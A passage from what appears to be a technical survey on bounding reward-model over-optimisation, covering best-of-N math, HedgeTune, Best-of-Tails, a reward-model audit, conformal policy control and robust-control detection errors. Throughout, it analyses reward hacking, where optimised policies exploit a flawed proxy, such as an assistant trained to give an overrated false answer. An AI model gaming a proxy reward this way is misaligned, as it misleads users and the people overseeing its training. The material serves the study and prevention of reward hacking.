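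| 0.01 | 2.0 nats | 8.7 nats |

A developer who knows only the number of comparisons could justify any limit from 2 to 13 nats. The rule is more useful for adjusting a limit that has already been measured, because *p* then cancels out. With eight times as much data, the limit would rise by between 1.0 and 2.1 nats, depending on which column is more accurate.

The assumption of normal rewards seems less serious. The gold scores for four sample prompts were visibly skewed, but the formula still fitted. A bigger gap is that the theorem does not predict over-optimisation. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so going beyond the budget increases KL without benefit but does no harm. In practice, the harm comes from proxies that are worse than this estimate.

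### Best-of-N and score percentiles

The KL divergence of best-of-N follows from where the winning answer ranks. Let *u* be an answer's percentile among the proxy scores for its prompt, written as a fraction. The best of N answers falls below *u* only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N, so the density of the winner's percentile is N*u*^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

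The formula gives a divergence of 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. It overstates the divergence if the model often repeats an answer.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the same density to connect N to the true reward. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true reward of answers at percentile *u*, then the true return of best-of-N is

*V*(N) = ∫ *Q*(*u*) × N*u*^(N−1) d*u*, from 0 to 1.

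The proxy affects the result only through its ranking of the answers, so rescaling its scores changes nothing. As the number of samples N grows, more of the winning answers come from the highest percentiles. With 64 samples, about half come from the top 1%.

For the three-answer assistant, *Q* is 0.4 up to the 70th percentile (answer A), 0.6 up to the 95th (answer B) and 0 above that (the false answer C).

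| N | KL from the formula | Actual KL | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The true return peaks at three samples, while the proxy return keeps rising.

### HedgeTune

A developer with a sample of labelled answers can find this peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called HedgeTune. It takes a proxy score and a true reward for each answer, converts the proxy scores into percentiles, and solves for the N at which *V*(N) stops rising. For the three-answer assistant, the solution is 2.75, which rounds to 3. HedgeTune can also tune the temperature in soft best-of-N, a version that chooses among the sampled answers at random but favours high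 scores.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with small proxy reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In cases where best-of-N over-optimised, HedgeTune found the peak in gold reward. Soft best-of-N with the tuned temperature reached the same peak and avoided the decline at larger N.

The method relies on a theorem that *V*(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but the theorem is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy reward and above the 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. The true return is 0.60 with three samples, 0.01 with 50 and almost 1 with 100,000, so *V*(N) turns at least twice. Gui and colleagues correctly prove the weaker result that *V*(N) has no more turning points than *Q*. Developers should therefore plot the whole curve, because a search for a single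 turning point could find a trough.

### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. It adjusts the selection rule for each prompt according to how the proxy scores bunch near their maximum. The method estimates a tail index, κ, such that the share of answers within a distance *x* of the maximum score is about *x*^(1/κ). On a scale from 0 to 1, about 1% of answers are within 0.1 of the maximum when κ is 0.5, and about 32% are when κ is 2.

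If κ is small, high scores are rare and the method weights them heavily, as a KL penalty would. If κ is large, the method moves towards the more cautious weights of a chi-squared penalty. Hsu and colleagues report that the method outperforms fixed rules on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, for a range of models.

Their argument depends on an upper bound on the loss of true reward, and that bound includes the proxy's average error under the starting policy. The three-answer example showed that the scores contain no information about that error. Gui and colleagues found that a different measure of score spread predicted failures worse than chance. This is only indirect evidence against Best-of-Tails, which they could not test because their data lacked the necessary scaling.

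### How the error tail affects large N

Whether a larger N eventually hurts depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues study a score that is the sum of a bounded true reward and an independent error. Suppose half the answers are correct and have a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. An answer with a score of 10 then has an error of 9 if it is correct and 10 if it is wrong.

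If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly correct. That ratio falls to 2.7 under a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and to 1.5 under a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the probability that an answer is correct, given its score.

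| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

In best-of-N sampling, drawing more samples always helps if the reward errors are normally distributed, but the benefit levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the true return eventually falls back to that of a random answer as N grows, so there is a finite best N. A KL budget can also fail under heavy-tailed errors.

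A higher correlation between proxy and true reward only postpones this decline. In simulations with very heavy tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32, but the true return still fell at larger N.

These results hold only if errors are the same size for good and bad answers. If the worst answers have the largest errors, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random. In one simulation of this kind, the true return fell as N grew, even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

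### An audit of 65 task and reward-model pairs

Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in public data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and reasoning, programming, and following instructions. Four language models had written 32 answers to each prompt, and a program could check whether each answer was correct. They compared the accuracy of the four answers that the reward model scored highest with the average accuracy of all 32.

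The top answers were less accurate than average in six of the 65 pairs, all of them in programming.

| Reward model | Answer pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

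For the last four, it was best not to use the reward model at all. They ranked fewer than half the answer pairs correctly, so a simple accuracy check would also have identified them. Across all the pairs, ranking accuracy was about as good as the tail audit at predicting where a limit on N would help.

To test the limits fairly, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half. If the top answers in one half were less accurate than average, they used that half to choose the best N and the other half to measure its effect. Otherwise, they kept N at 32. The limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average in the six failing pairs and by 0.85 points across all 65. Soft best-of-N, tuned on the same halves, did about as well.

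The audit covers language models and reward models from around 2024, so current ones may fail more or less often. A limit measured on one language model also may not hold for another. On programming tasks, the answers Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did.

The input format can also affect the best N. In a separate mathematics test, the best N for one reward model fell from 64 to 4 when the researchers gave it only the answer, placed where the user's question normally goes. The drop disappeared when they used the normal layout with a placeholder for the question.

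### Why a finite pool cannot certify a larger N

Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of sampled answers can show that a higher N is safe, even if accuracy rises all the way to the largest N the pool allows. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of answers, their true returns at N differ by at most N × δ times the range of the reward. For any pool, δ can therefore be small enough that a flaw confined to those top answers has almost no effect within the pool, but the flaw still determines the outcome once N is much larger than 1/δ.

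Suppose the assistant gave the false answer C once in a million times and answer B 30% of the time. With pools of 32 samples, the true return would be 0.60, the highest possible, and C would appear in about one pool in 30,000. With 10 million samples, the assistant would almost always answer C.

Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from 1,000 samples to 60,000, which is good evidence that their proxies had no sudden flaw in that range, but it can't rule one out at larger N or in another reward model. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the scores of incorrect answers to see how quickly the tail falls off. This has the same limitation, because a heavy-tailed error can be too rare to appear in the sample and still eventually dominate as N grows. Gui and colleagues also advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

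### What the methods need

Developers can also watch for the decline during training instead of presetting a limit. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops a training run after *k* consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the best earlier version. Developers still have to choose *k*. If the true score is flat and each measurement has independent noise, any four consecutive measurements have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three falls in a row, so a small *k* would soon stop a run by chance. The evaluation also has to track the true reward more closely than the proxy does.

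| Method | Evidence needed | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation curves | Gold scores at several KL divergences | Tuned on a gold model |
| Log-of-data rule | The overlap *p*, or one measured peak | Assumed if *p* is a guess; otherwise extrapolated from a tuned value |
| HedgeTune | True rewards for a sample of answers | Tuned on true rewards |
| Best-of-Tails | Proxy scores only | Calculated from the proxy |
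| Tail audit | Checkable or human-labelled answers | Tuned, then tested on held-out labels |
| *EvalStop* | Repeated trustworthy evaluations | Assumed or tuned *k* |

This evidence is easier to collect when a program can check the answers. The tail audit used about 500 prompts per task with 32 answers each. That is about 16,000 judgements per task, which a program can make but which would be a large job for human labellers. The HedgeTune experiment used about 10 million gold scores. A gold model can supply that many, but the resulting limit is only as good as the gold model.

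These papers report experiments and propose tools, but none presents a limit that a developer has set for a released model. Gui and colleagues come closest to a practical procedure, which they describe as an audit to run before deployment. Its limits apply only to the task, language model and reward model tested.

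## Estimating the bound from labelled samples

Developers use the methods above to look for the point where the true reward peaks. They can also use labelled samples to estimate a misspecification bound directly, with a confidence level. They can do this before optimising anything, because the samples come from the reference policy.

### Estimating the correlation

Liu and colleagues outline a procedure for estimating the correlation *r*, which sets the penalty in their max-min method. Developers run the reference policy, sample *n* state-action pairs and obtain the true reward for each. They then compute the correlation between the true and proxy rewards, find a confidence interval for it, and use the lower end as *r* in training.

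The interval comes from Fisher's transformation. If the sample correlation is *r̂*, the quantity *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r̂*)/(1 − *r̂*)] is approximately normal, with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). For an *r̂* of 0.5, *z* is 0.549. With 100 labels the standard error is 0.102, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.350 to 0.748. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.63. The table shows the penalty weight that the lower endpoint implies.

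| Labels | 95% interval for *r* | Max-min weight at the lower end, √(1 − *r*²)/*r* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.73 |

With 100 labels, the penalty is about 60% heavier than it would be if the developers knew *r* exactly, and with 1,000 labels it is 14% heavier. Liu and colleagues also suggest using both ends of the interval, but the upper end makes no difference for a policy that raises the proxy return, because such a policy's worst case is always at the lowest correlation.

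Fisher's interval assumes that the samples are independent and that the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution. Liu and colleagues don't discuss either condition, and both can easily fail. Consecutive steps in a run are similar, so 1,000 steps from ten runs contain much less information than 1,000 steps each taken from a different run.

The three-answer assistant shows what can happen when the rewards are far from normally distributed. In the version that gives the overrated answer C only 0.1% of the time, the actual correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.94. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 labelled answers are C. If none are, the two rewards agree on every label, the sample correlation is exactly 1, and the confidence interval shrinks to that single value. The penalty weight is then zero, so the developers train an assistant that always answers C.

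Random noise in the labels lowers the measured correlation, which errs on the safe side. If noise makes up half the variance of the labels, a true correlation of 0.7 would be measured as about 0.5. Mistakes that the labellers share with the reward model raise the measured correlation. Liu and colleagues mention active learning as a way to get labels. Active learning picks samples deliberately, but *r* describes the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, so developers would have to reweight those samples.

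Liu and colleagues did not run this procedure. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed from reference-policy samples that the two rewards were correlated in all five environments, but did not use the correlation to set the penalty.

A good estimate of *r* may not lead to the best policy. In the traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues' policies earned −750 and −733 when trained with an *r* of 0.3 and 0.4, compared with −1,004 for the reference policy, but −1,034 when trained with an *r* of 0.5. A developer who had measured 0.5 would probably have done better using the cautious lower end of the range from 100 labels than the estimate itself.

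### Measuring the distance between rewards

An estimate of *r* covers only what the reference policy does. A bound that holds for every policy requires comparing the two rewards across all states and actions.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for this purpose. The calculation begins by putting each reward into a standard form, which removes differences that never affect how policies compare. For example, a reward might pay the agent for entering a state and charge it an equivalent amount for leaving. One suitable standard form is the average over possible next states of

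reward − value of the current state + γ × value of the next state,

where γ is the discount factor and the values are the expected returns of some fixed policy under that reward. The calculation then divides each result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures the distance between the two.

Like the projected angle described earlier, the distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. If a change of policy does not lower the proxy return, then

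loss of true return ≤ *U* × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × distance,

where *U* is a constant for the environment and the chosen metric. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower limit, so a large distance always means that some change of this kind does substantial harm.

If developers use Euclidean lengths and the shortest possible standard form, the distance equals 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the projected angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. Developers could therefore calculate the angle for the rule from an estimate of the distance. For the three-answer assistant, the angle of 142° corresponds to a distance of 1.89 out of a possible 2.

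The distances worked well in small environments, where exact calculation is possible. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. Distance correlated with regret at 0.86 for one of their metrics and at 0.78 for each of two earlier metrics.

Estimates from samples were much less accurate. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90, though it should have been zero. Skalse and colleagues think this probably happened because the estimate sums absolute values, so noise always adds to it. They note that the estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order. A correct ranking is enough to choose between proxies but not to set a bound. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 53°, so a developer who used it as the bound would reject every training step more than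 37° from the proxy, even if the proxy were perfect.

Both rewards in these tests were known formulas. If the true reward exists only as expert judgement, experts would have to score a sample of transitions, and developers would have to work out the value terms from those scores, perhaps by fitting a reward function to them. Skalse and colleagues don't provide a procedure for this. The experts would also need to score behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never shows, so the labelling would take more work than for *r*.

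### Conformal risk control

Developers have to convert even a good estimate of reward error into a limit on training, whereas conformal methods set the limit directly.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts one setting so that the average loss on a new case stays within a tolerance α. Suppose a system answers medical questions and deletes any claim whose confidence score is below a threshold. The loss is 1 if a false claim remains and 0 otherwise. Developers label the claims for *n* questions and choose the lowest threshold at which

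(total loss on the *n* questions + largest possible loss) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 questions and a tolerance of 10%, at most nine answers may still contain a false claim, because the calculation adds a loss of 1 for the next question, whose result is unknown. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its average loss is at most 10%. This holds regardless of how the model works or how the losses are distributed.

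However, the method assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to losses that can go up as well as down, such as the share of the remaining claims that are false. If an answer has one true claim and one false claim, and the filter deletes the true one first, that share rises from 50% to 100%. The extended version starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until just before the estimated loss first exceeds α. The guarantee becomes α plus a term that is small if the loss changes smoothly with the threshold and no single question has much influence on the choice of threshold.

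### Conformal Policy Control

The main method in the paper controls a policy instead of a filter. It needs a safe reference policy and an optimised policy, which can come from any training method. The procedure has five steps:

1. Developers run the safe policy, record the loss from each action, and set some of the records aside for calibration.
2. The user states the highest acceptable average loss, α.
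3. For a given cap β (not the KL coefficient), developers construct a capped policy. Each action gets its probability under the optimised policy or β times its probability under the safe policy, whichever is lower. They then rescale the results to add up to one.
4. They estimate the capped policy's average loss from the calibration records. Each record counts in proportion to how much more likely the capped policy makes that action. They also add an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and loss.
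5. They start with the smallest cap, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it until the estimate exceeds α. They keep the last cap that passed.

Developers can produce the capped policy's actions by rejection sampling, without further training. The system draws an action from the safe policy and computes the ratio of the action's probability under the optimised policy to β times its probability under the safe policy. It accepts the action with probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws another and repeats the test.

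For example, suppose the safe policy is the original three-answer assistant, which gives the false answer C 5% of the time. The optimised policy is the one trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1, which gives C 89% of the time. The loss is 1 for C and 0 for A and B, and the user tolerates an average loss of 10%. The table assumes that the labelled answers contain A, B and C in exactly the safe policy's proportions.

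| Labelled answers | Cap, β | Largest increase in any answer's probability | Share of C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.047 | 1.05 times | 5.3% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 1.69 times | 8.5% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.147 | 1.96 times | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0.154 | 2 times | 10% | 0.46 |

With few labels, the imaginary record outweighs them and the policy barely changes. With unlimited labels, the policy matches that of a quantiliser with *q* at 0.5. The quantiliser's designer had to know in advance that the base policy's average cost was 0.05, whereas here the labels provide that information.

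Because of the imaginary record, a smaller tolerance requires more harmless records. With a tolerance of 0.1%, developers need 999 harmless records before even the safe policy passes. They need about 10,000 to let any action become ten times as likely.

A cap on likelihood ratios also limits the KL divergence. KL averages the logarithms of these ratios, so it can't exceed ln β if no ratio exceeds β. But this method rescales the probabilities after applying the cap, which raises all the ratios. If the probabilities add up to ψ before rescaling, the largest ratio can reach β/ψ, so the limit on KL is ln(β/ψ). In the last row of the table, β is 0.154 and ψ is 0.077, so the limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The actual divergence is 0.19 nats. Using ln β would give a negative limit, which no policy could meet.

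In Conformal Policy Control, the user states how much harm is tolerable, and the procedure uses data to determine how far the policy may move. This reverses the usual order, in which someone picks a KL coefficient or a radius and learns only later how much harm it allows. Damani and colleagues, for example, used a similar cap on likelihood ratios in 2023 but treated the threshold as a setting to tune. The user's tolerance for harm is still a judgement, but like the performance targets in robust satisficing, it is easier to justify than a radius or a KL budget.

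The tolerance can also apply to reward error. In the example, the loss is how much the proxy overrates an answer, so a limit of 10% guarantees that the true return is at most 0.10 below the proxy return.

### The experiments

The theorem behind the method limits the average loss to

α + (the larger of α and *B* − α) × ε,

where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record is replaced with another. With α at 10%, *B* at 1 and ε at 1%, the limit is 10.9%. The theorem requires exact weights, which are impractical to compute once several policies have contributed data. The experiments therefore used approximations that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

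The first experiment tested the extended filter, not policy control, on about 4,850 medical questions. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims never exceeded the tolerance, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and labelled their claims true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on which claims it labelled false.

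In the second experiment, a model started with 48 records and chose ten more to learn from. The experiment used three datasets with between 1,503 and 33,005 records. The researchers marked unusual records, which an uncontrolled learner tended to pick, as likely to be infeasible. Conformal Policy Control kept infeasible choices within the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the uncontrolled learner.

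The third experiment resembled protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens over 20 rounds of direct preference optimisation. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Conformal Policy Control held the rate of invalid proposals to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones. A failure rate of 60% may be fine for simulated molecules, but most safety applications need much lower tolerances, and this result gives little evidence about those.

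Prinster and colleagues also compared Conformal Policy Control with manual tuning. They ran a standard optimiser at three temperatures, and its rate of rule violations exceeded the 40% tolerance at each one. With Conformal Policy Control, the same optimiser's rate was well below 40%.

These results are encouraging for choosing a cap from data. But none of the experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences, so they don't show how well the method limits reward hacking.

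### What the guarantee assumes

The safe policy's average loss must be no higher than α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a weak requirement, since any baseline will do if the user accepts its risk. In practice, the loss must be somewhat below α. If both are exactly 5%, the imaginary record pushes the estimate over the limit, and the developers have to keep the safe policy. The method also can't introduce new behaviour, because an action that the safe policy never takes still has a probability of zero after capping.

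The losses must be correct. If reviewers notice only half of the assistant's false answers, then with plenty of labels and a tolerance of 10%, the capped policy would give answer C 20% of the time. If they noticed none, nothing would limit how often the policy gave that answer. The method replaces an assumption about the size of the proxy's error with an assumption that someone can recognise the error in a sample.

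The environment must also stay the same, because the weights correct for the change in policy but not for users who start asking different questions. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur. Tasks with many steps are harder. Developers could treat a whole sequence of steps as one action, but the ratios for each step then multiply, as they do in repeated quantilisation. If a policy makes each of 100 steps 1.05 times as likely, it makes the whole sequence about 130 times as likely.

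The guarantee limits only the average loss. If a tenth of questions are on a specialised topic, an assistant could meet a 10% tolerance while giving false answers to 91% of those questions and 1% of the rest. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample may deploy a policy that exceeds the tolerance. The theorem assumes a maximum loss, so it doesn't cover harms of unlimited size.

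### High-confidence policy improvement

An older approach accounts for unlucky samples. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement, which applies concentration inequalities to estimates of a policy's performance. Thomas and colleagues extended this in 2019 to Seldonian algorithms. The user specifies a constraint and a confidence level, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data show, with that confidence, that it meets the constraint. Later versions cover fairness constraints, environments that change over time, and populations whose make-up shifts between training and deployment.

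This guarantee is stronger and needs more data. For the three-answer assistant, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple concentration inequality, would let an answer become at most 1.13 times as likely with 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, compared with 1.96 times under Conformal Policy Control. With 100 labels, it could not certify even the safe policy at a tolerance of 10%. Tighter inequalities would narrow the gap. Prinster and colleagues say that one of the two alternatives in the medical experiment was more cautious than their filter because it used concentration inequalities.

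A Seldonian algorithm can reject a policy that is too risky, but it can't make another developer's finished policy safe. Conformal Policy Control can cap such a policy and still use part of what it learned.

Developers could combine the two by choosing a cap with Conformal Policy Control and then testing the capped policy on a separate set of labels from the safe policy. If the cap let answers B and C become 1.5 times as likely, the assistant would give the false answer 7.5% of the time. Developers using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 5,400 further labels to confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

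## Bounds set by what the data cannot rule out

Developers can estimate a bound from labelled samples when they can collect more labels, but economists usually can't collect more data. A central bank has one history of its country's economy, perhaps 200 quarters long, and many different models fit it about equally well. Economists who work on robust control therefore guard against models that they often couldn't distinguish from their preferred one using a record of that length. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this approach with several co-authors.

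### Multiplier and constraint forms

The decision maker starts with an approximating model, a best guess at how the economy behaves, and suspects that it is wrong. As in Hahami and colleagues' treatment of uncertain rewards, an imaginary adversary may choose a less favourable model but incurs a penalty of θ for each nat of KL divergence from the approximating model. (This θ is unrelated to the projected angle in the stopping rule.) The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−*U*/θ), where *U* is the outcome's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Bad outcomes are therefore more likely in the resulting worst-case model. A high θ keeps that model close to the approximating model, and an infinite θ means complete trust in the approximating model.

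Economists call this the multiplier form. In the constraint form, the adversary faces no penalty but has a fixed limit on the total divergence, and θ is the Lagrange multiplier on that limit. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online economics lecture, shows that for a given stream of consumption, the two forms give the same worst-case model and the same asset prices if θ matches the limit. The value of the outcome differs between them because the multiplier form adds the adversary's penalty back.

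Neither form specifies what θ should be. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose choosing θ by how hard the worst-case model would be to detect.

### Detection error probabilities

Dennis (2005), in *Robust Control with Commitment*, describes how to calculate this by simulation:

1. Pick a value of θ and find the worst-case model that goes with it.
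2. Simulate many histories from the approximating model, each as long as the real record. Count how often the worst-case model gives the history a higher likelihood, so that a likelihood test would pick the wrong model.
3. Simulate histories from the worst-case model and count how often the test wrongly picks the approximating model.
4. Average the two error rates to get the detection error probability.
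5. Adjust θ until this average reaches a chosen level, such as 10%. If the average is too low, the worst case is too easy to detect and θ should rise.

An average of 50% means the test does no better than a coin toss, and an average near zero means the data would almost always reveal the difference.

Simple cases need no simulation. Suppose each observation follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the worst-case model shifts the mean by *w*. Over *T* observations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of *w*√*T* and favours the correct model by *w*²*T*/2 on average. The test fails when chance outweighs that advantage, which has probability

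detection error = Φ(−*w*√*T*/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error of 10%, *w*√*T*/2 must be 1.28, so *w* is 2.56/√*T*. With 200 observations, the permitted shift is 0.18 standard deviations. The KL divergence is *w*²/2 per observation, or about 3.3 nats in total.

| Detection error | Permitted shift, 200 observations | Permitted shift, 800 observations | Total KL divergence (nats) |
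|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 10.8 |

The limit on total divergence depends only on the error level, so the limit per observation falls in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of observations. Four times as much data halves the permitted shift.

For more complicated models, Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the detection error. In the normal case the bound is ½e^(−*w*²*T*/8). For a shift of 0.18, the bound is 22%, while the actual error is 10%. A designer who set the bound to 10% would allow a shift of 0.25, for which the actual error is 3.6%. Okubo shows how to compute the exact detection error for several widely used models of consumption in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*.

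### An application to asset prices

In the data that QuantEcon uses, American stocks returned about two percentage points more per quarter than safe bonds. To explain this gap by people's dislike of risk, a standard model needs a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50. The economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found such a high value in people's insurance or investment choices. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) argue that the coefficient mostly measures people's doubts about their model of the economy, and use detection errors to set its size.

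QuantEcon recomputes the results for 235 quarters of data, in which consumption growth averaged 0.495% per quarter with a standard deviation of 0.5%. At a detection error of 10%, the worst-case model lowers growth by 0.167 standard deviations, to 0.411% per quarter. The difference is hard to detect in the data, but it compounds, so consumption would typically be about 18% lower after 60 years.

People who guard against this model price assets as if their risk aversion were 34. QuantEcon puts the cost of their doubts at 8.7% of consumption, compared with 0.25% for ordinary economic fluctuations. The cost rises to about 18% under the same worst-case model in the constraint form, which does not add the adversary's penalty back.

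A detection error of 10% explains about two thirds of the reward for risk in these data, and explaining all of it would take an error of about 3%. Anderson and colleagues similarly conclude that plausible doubts can explain much but not all of the gap between stocks and bonds.

Calibrating by detection error has a practical advantage over setting θ directly, because a given detection error means the same thing in every model. The θ that gives a 10% detection error is 6.0 in QuantEcon's first model and 1.2 in its second, where consumption tends to return to a trend. Yet Barillas and colleagues found that asset prices were virtually identical when they held the detection error fixed. Dennis needed θ values from 3.1 to 39 to reach 10% in two models of monetary policy, each formulated in two ways. KL coefficients are also hard to compare across models.

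### Radii from hypothetical tests

Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, calculate the radius of the uncertainty set before solving the decision problem. They imagine testing the approximating model against an alternative at some future date. The user sets the probability of rejecting the approximating model when it is correct (a type I error) and the probability of keeping it when the alternative is correct (a type II error). The uncertainty set contains every alternative for which the test would make a type II error with at least the chosen probability.

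With the conventional values of 5% and 20%, the radius is

(1.64 + 0.84)/√*T* = 2.48/√*T*,

which corresponds to a total KL divergence of 3.08 nats or a chi-squared divergence of 468. This is close to the earlier calibration, since a shift of that size has a detection error of about 11%. Balter and Pelsser prove that the limit also works for shifts that vary over time and depend on earlier events, provided that they never exceed the radius. Because the radius does not depend on the decision maker's objective, the same set can serve many decisions.

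Here *T* is the number of years the user expects the model's structure to stay the same. Balter and Pelsser don't set *T* to the length of the past record because the user has already used those data to build the model, and because past data can't reveal future changes. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes *T* an assumption.

The choice of *T* matters a great deal in the investment example. Stocks return four percentage points more per year than a safe account, with a volatility of 16%. An investor with a risk aversion of 1 who trusts the model would borrow money to put 156% of their wealth into stocks. With a *T* of 200 years the share falls to 47%, and with 100 years it falls to 1.25%. Below about 98 years, the investor would hold no stocks. Choosing *T* within this range is hard because few people could say whether the structure of financial markets will last for one century or two.

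### What a detection error leaves open

The data determine how θ relates to the detection error, but someone still has to choose the error level. In the consumption example, the cost of people's doubts is 5.6% at an error level of 20% and 11.3% at a level of 5%. The error level describes how well a test would separate two particular models. It is not a confidence level, so a level of 10% does not give the probability that the true model is in the set.

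The 10% level is more cautious than it may seem. If the mean in the approximating model is the average of the past data, the worst-case mean is 2.56 standard errors away. An ordinary test at the 5% level would reject it using the data already collected. For a mean, a 10% detection error permits almost exactly the same range as a 99% confidence interval. (The formula that Blesch and Eisenhauer use for robust Markov decision processes gives a smaller radius at 95% confidence, 1.92 nats divided by the number of observations, compared with 3.28.)

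Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, and gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. They still find the test useful for judging how much caution is reasonable.

A worst-case model can pass the test and still be hard to believe. Dennis studied a central bank in an economy where prices and wages adjust slowly. At a detection error of 10%, the bank's worst-case model gave technology shocks a persistence above 1, so each shock on its own would keep growing instead of fading. Only feedback from other parts of the model kept the economy stable. An economist might well exclude such a model for reasons that the likelihood test doesn't take into account.

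Dennis also found that the test can miss large differences in behaviour. In 2003, Hansen and Sargent published a method for working out what happens when a central bank acts cautiously but its model is correct. Dennis showed that the method was generally invalid, and Hansen and Sargent later revised their formulation. In the slow-adjustment economy, the faulty method could produce explosive swings in interest rates and output while the detection error stayed above 49%. The test missed these swings because it depended only on the shocks hitting the economy, which the mistake did not affect.

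When a reward is misspecified, an error that is hard to detect can still do great harm, as the growth example shows. Training on a proxy reward makes this worse, because it can turn a very rare mistake into the policy's usual answer.

### What a version for rewards would require

To apply the method to reward error, developers would need data whose likelihood depends on the true reward. For the three-answer assistant, answer C could be worth 1.0, as the proxy indicates, or it could be a falsehood worth 0. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so a test based on them has a detection error of 50%, however many scores the developers collect.

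True-reward labels on the reference policy's answers would help, but only when C appears among them. If the labels are exact, the test must guess when C is absent, so the detection error is half the probability that C never appears. The number of labels needed to reach 10% depends on how often the assistant gives that answer:

| Share of answer C | Detection error with 200 labels | Labels needed for 10% |
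|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.01% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 41% | 1,609 |

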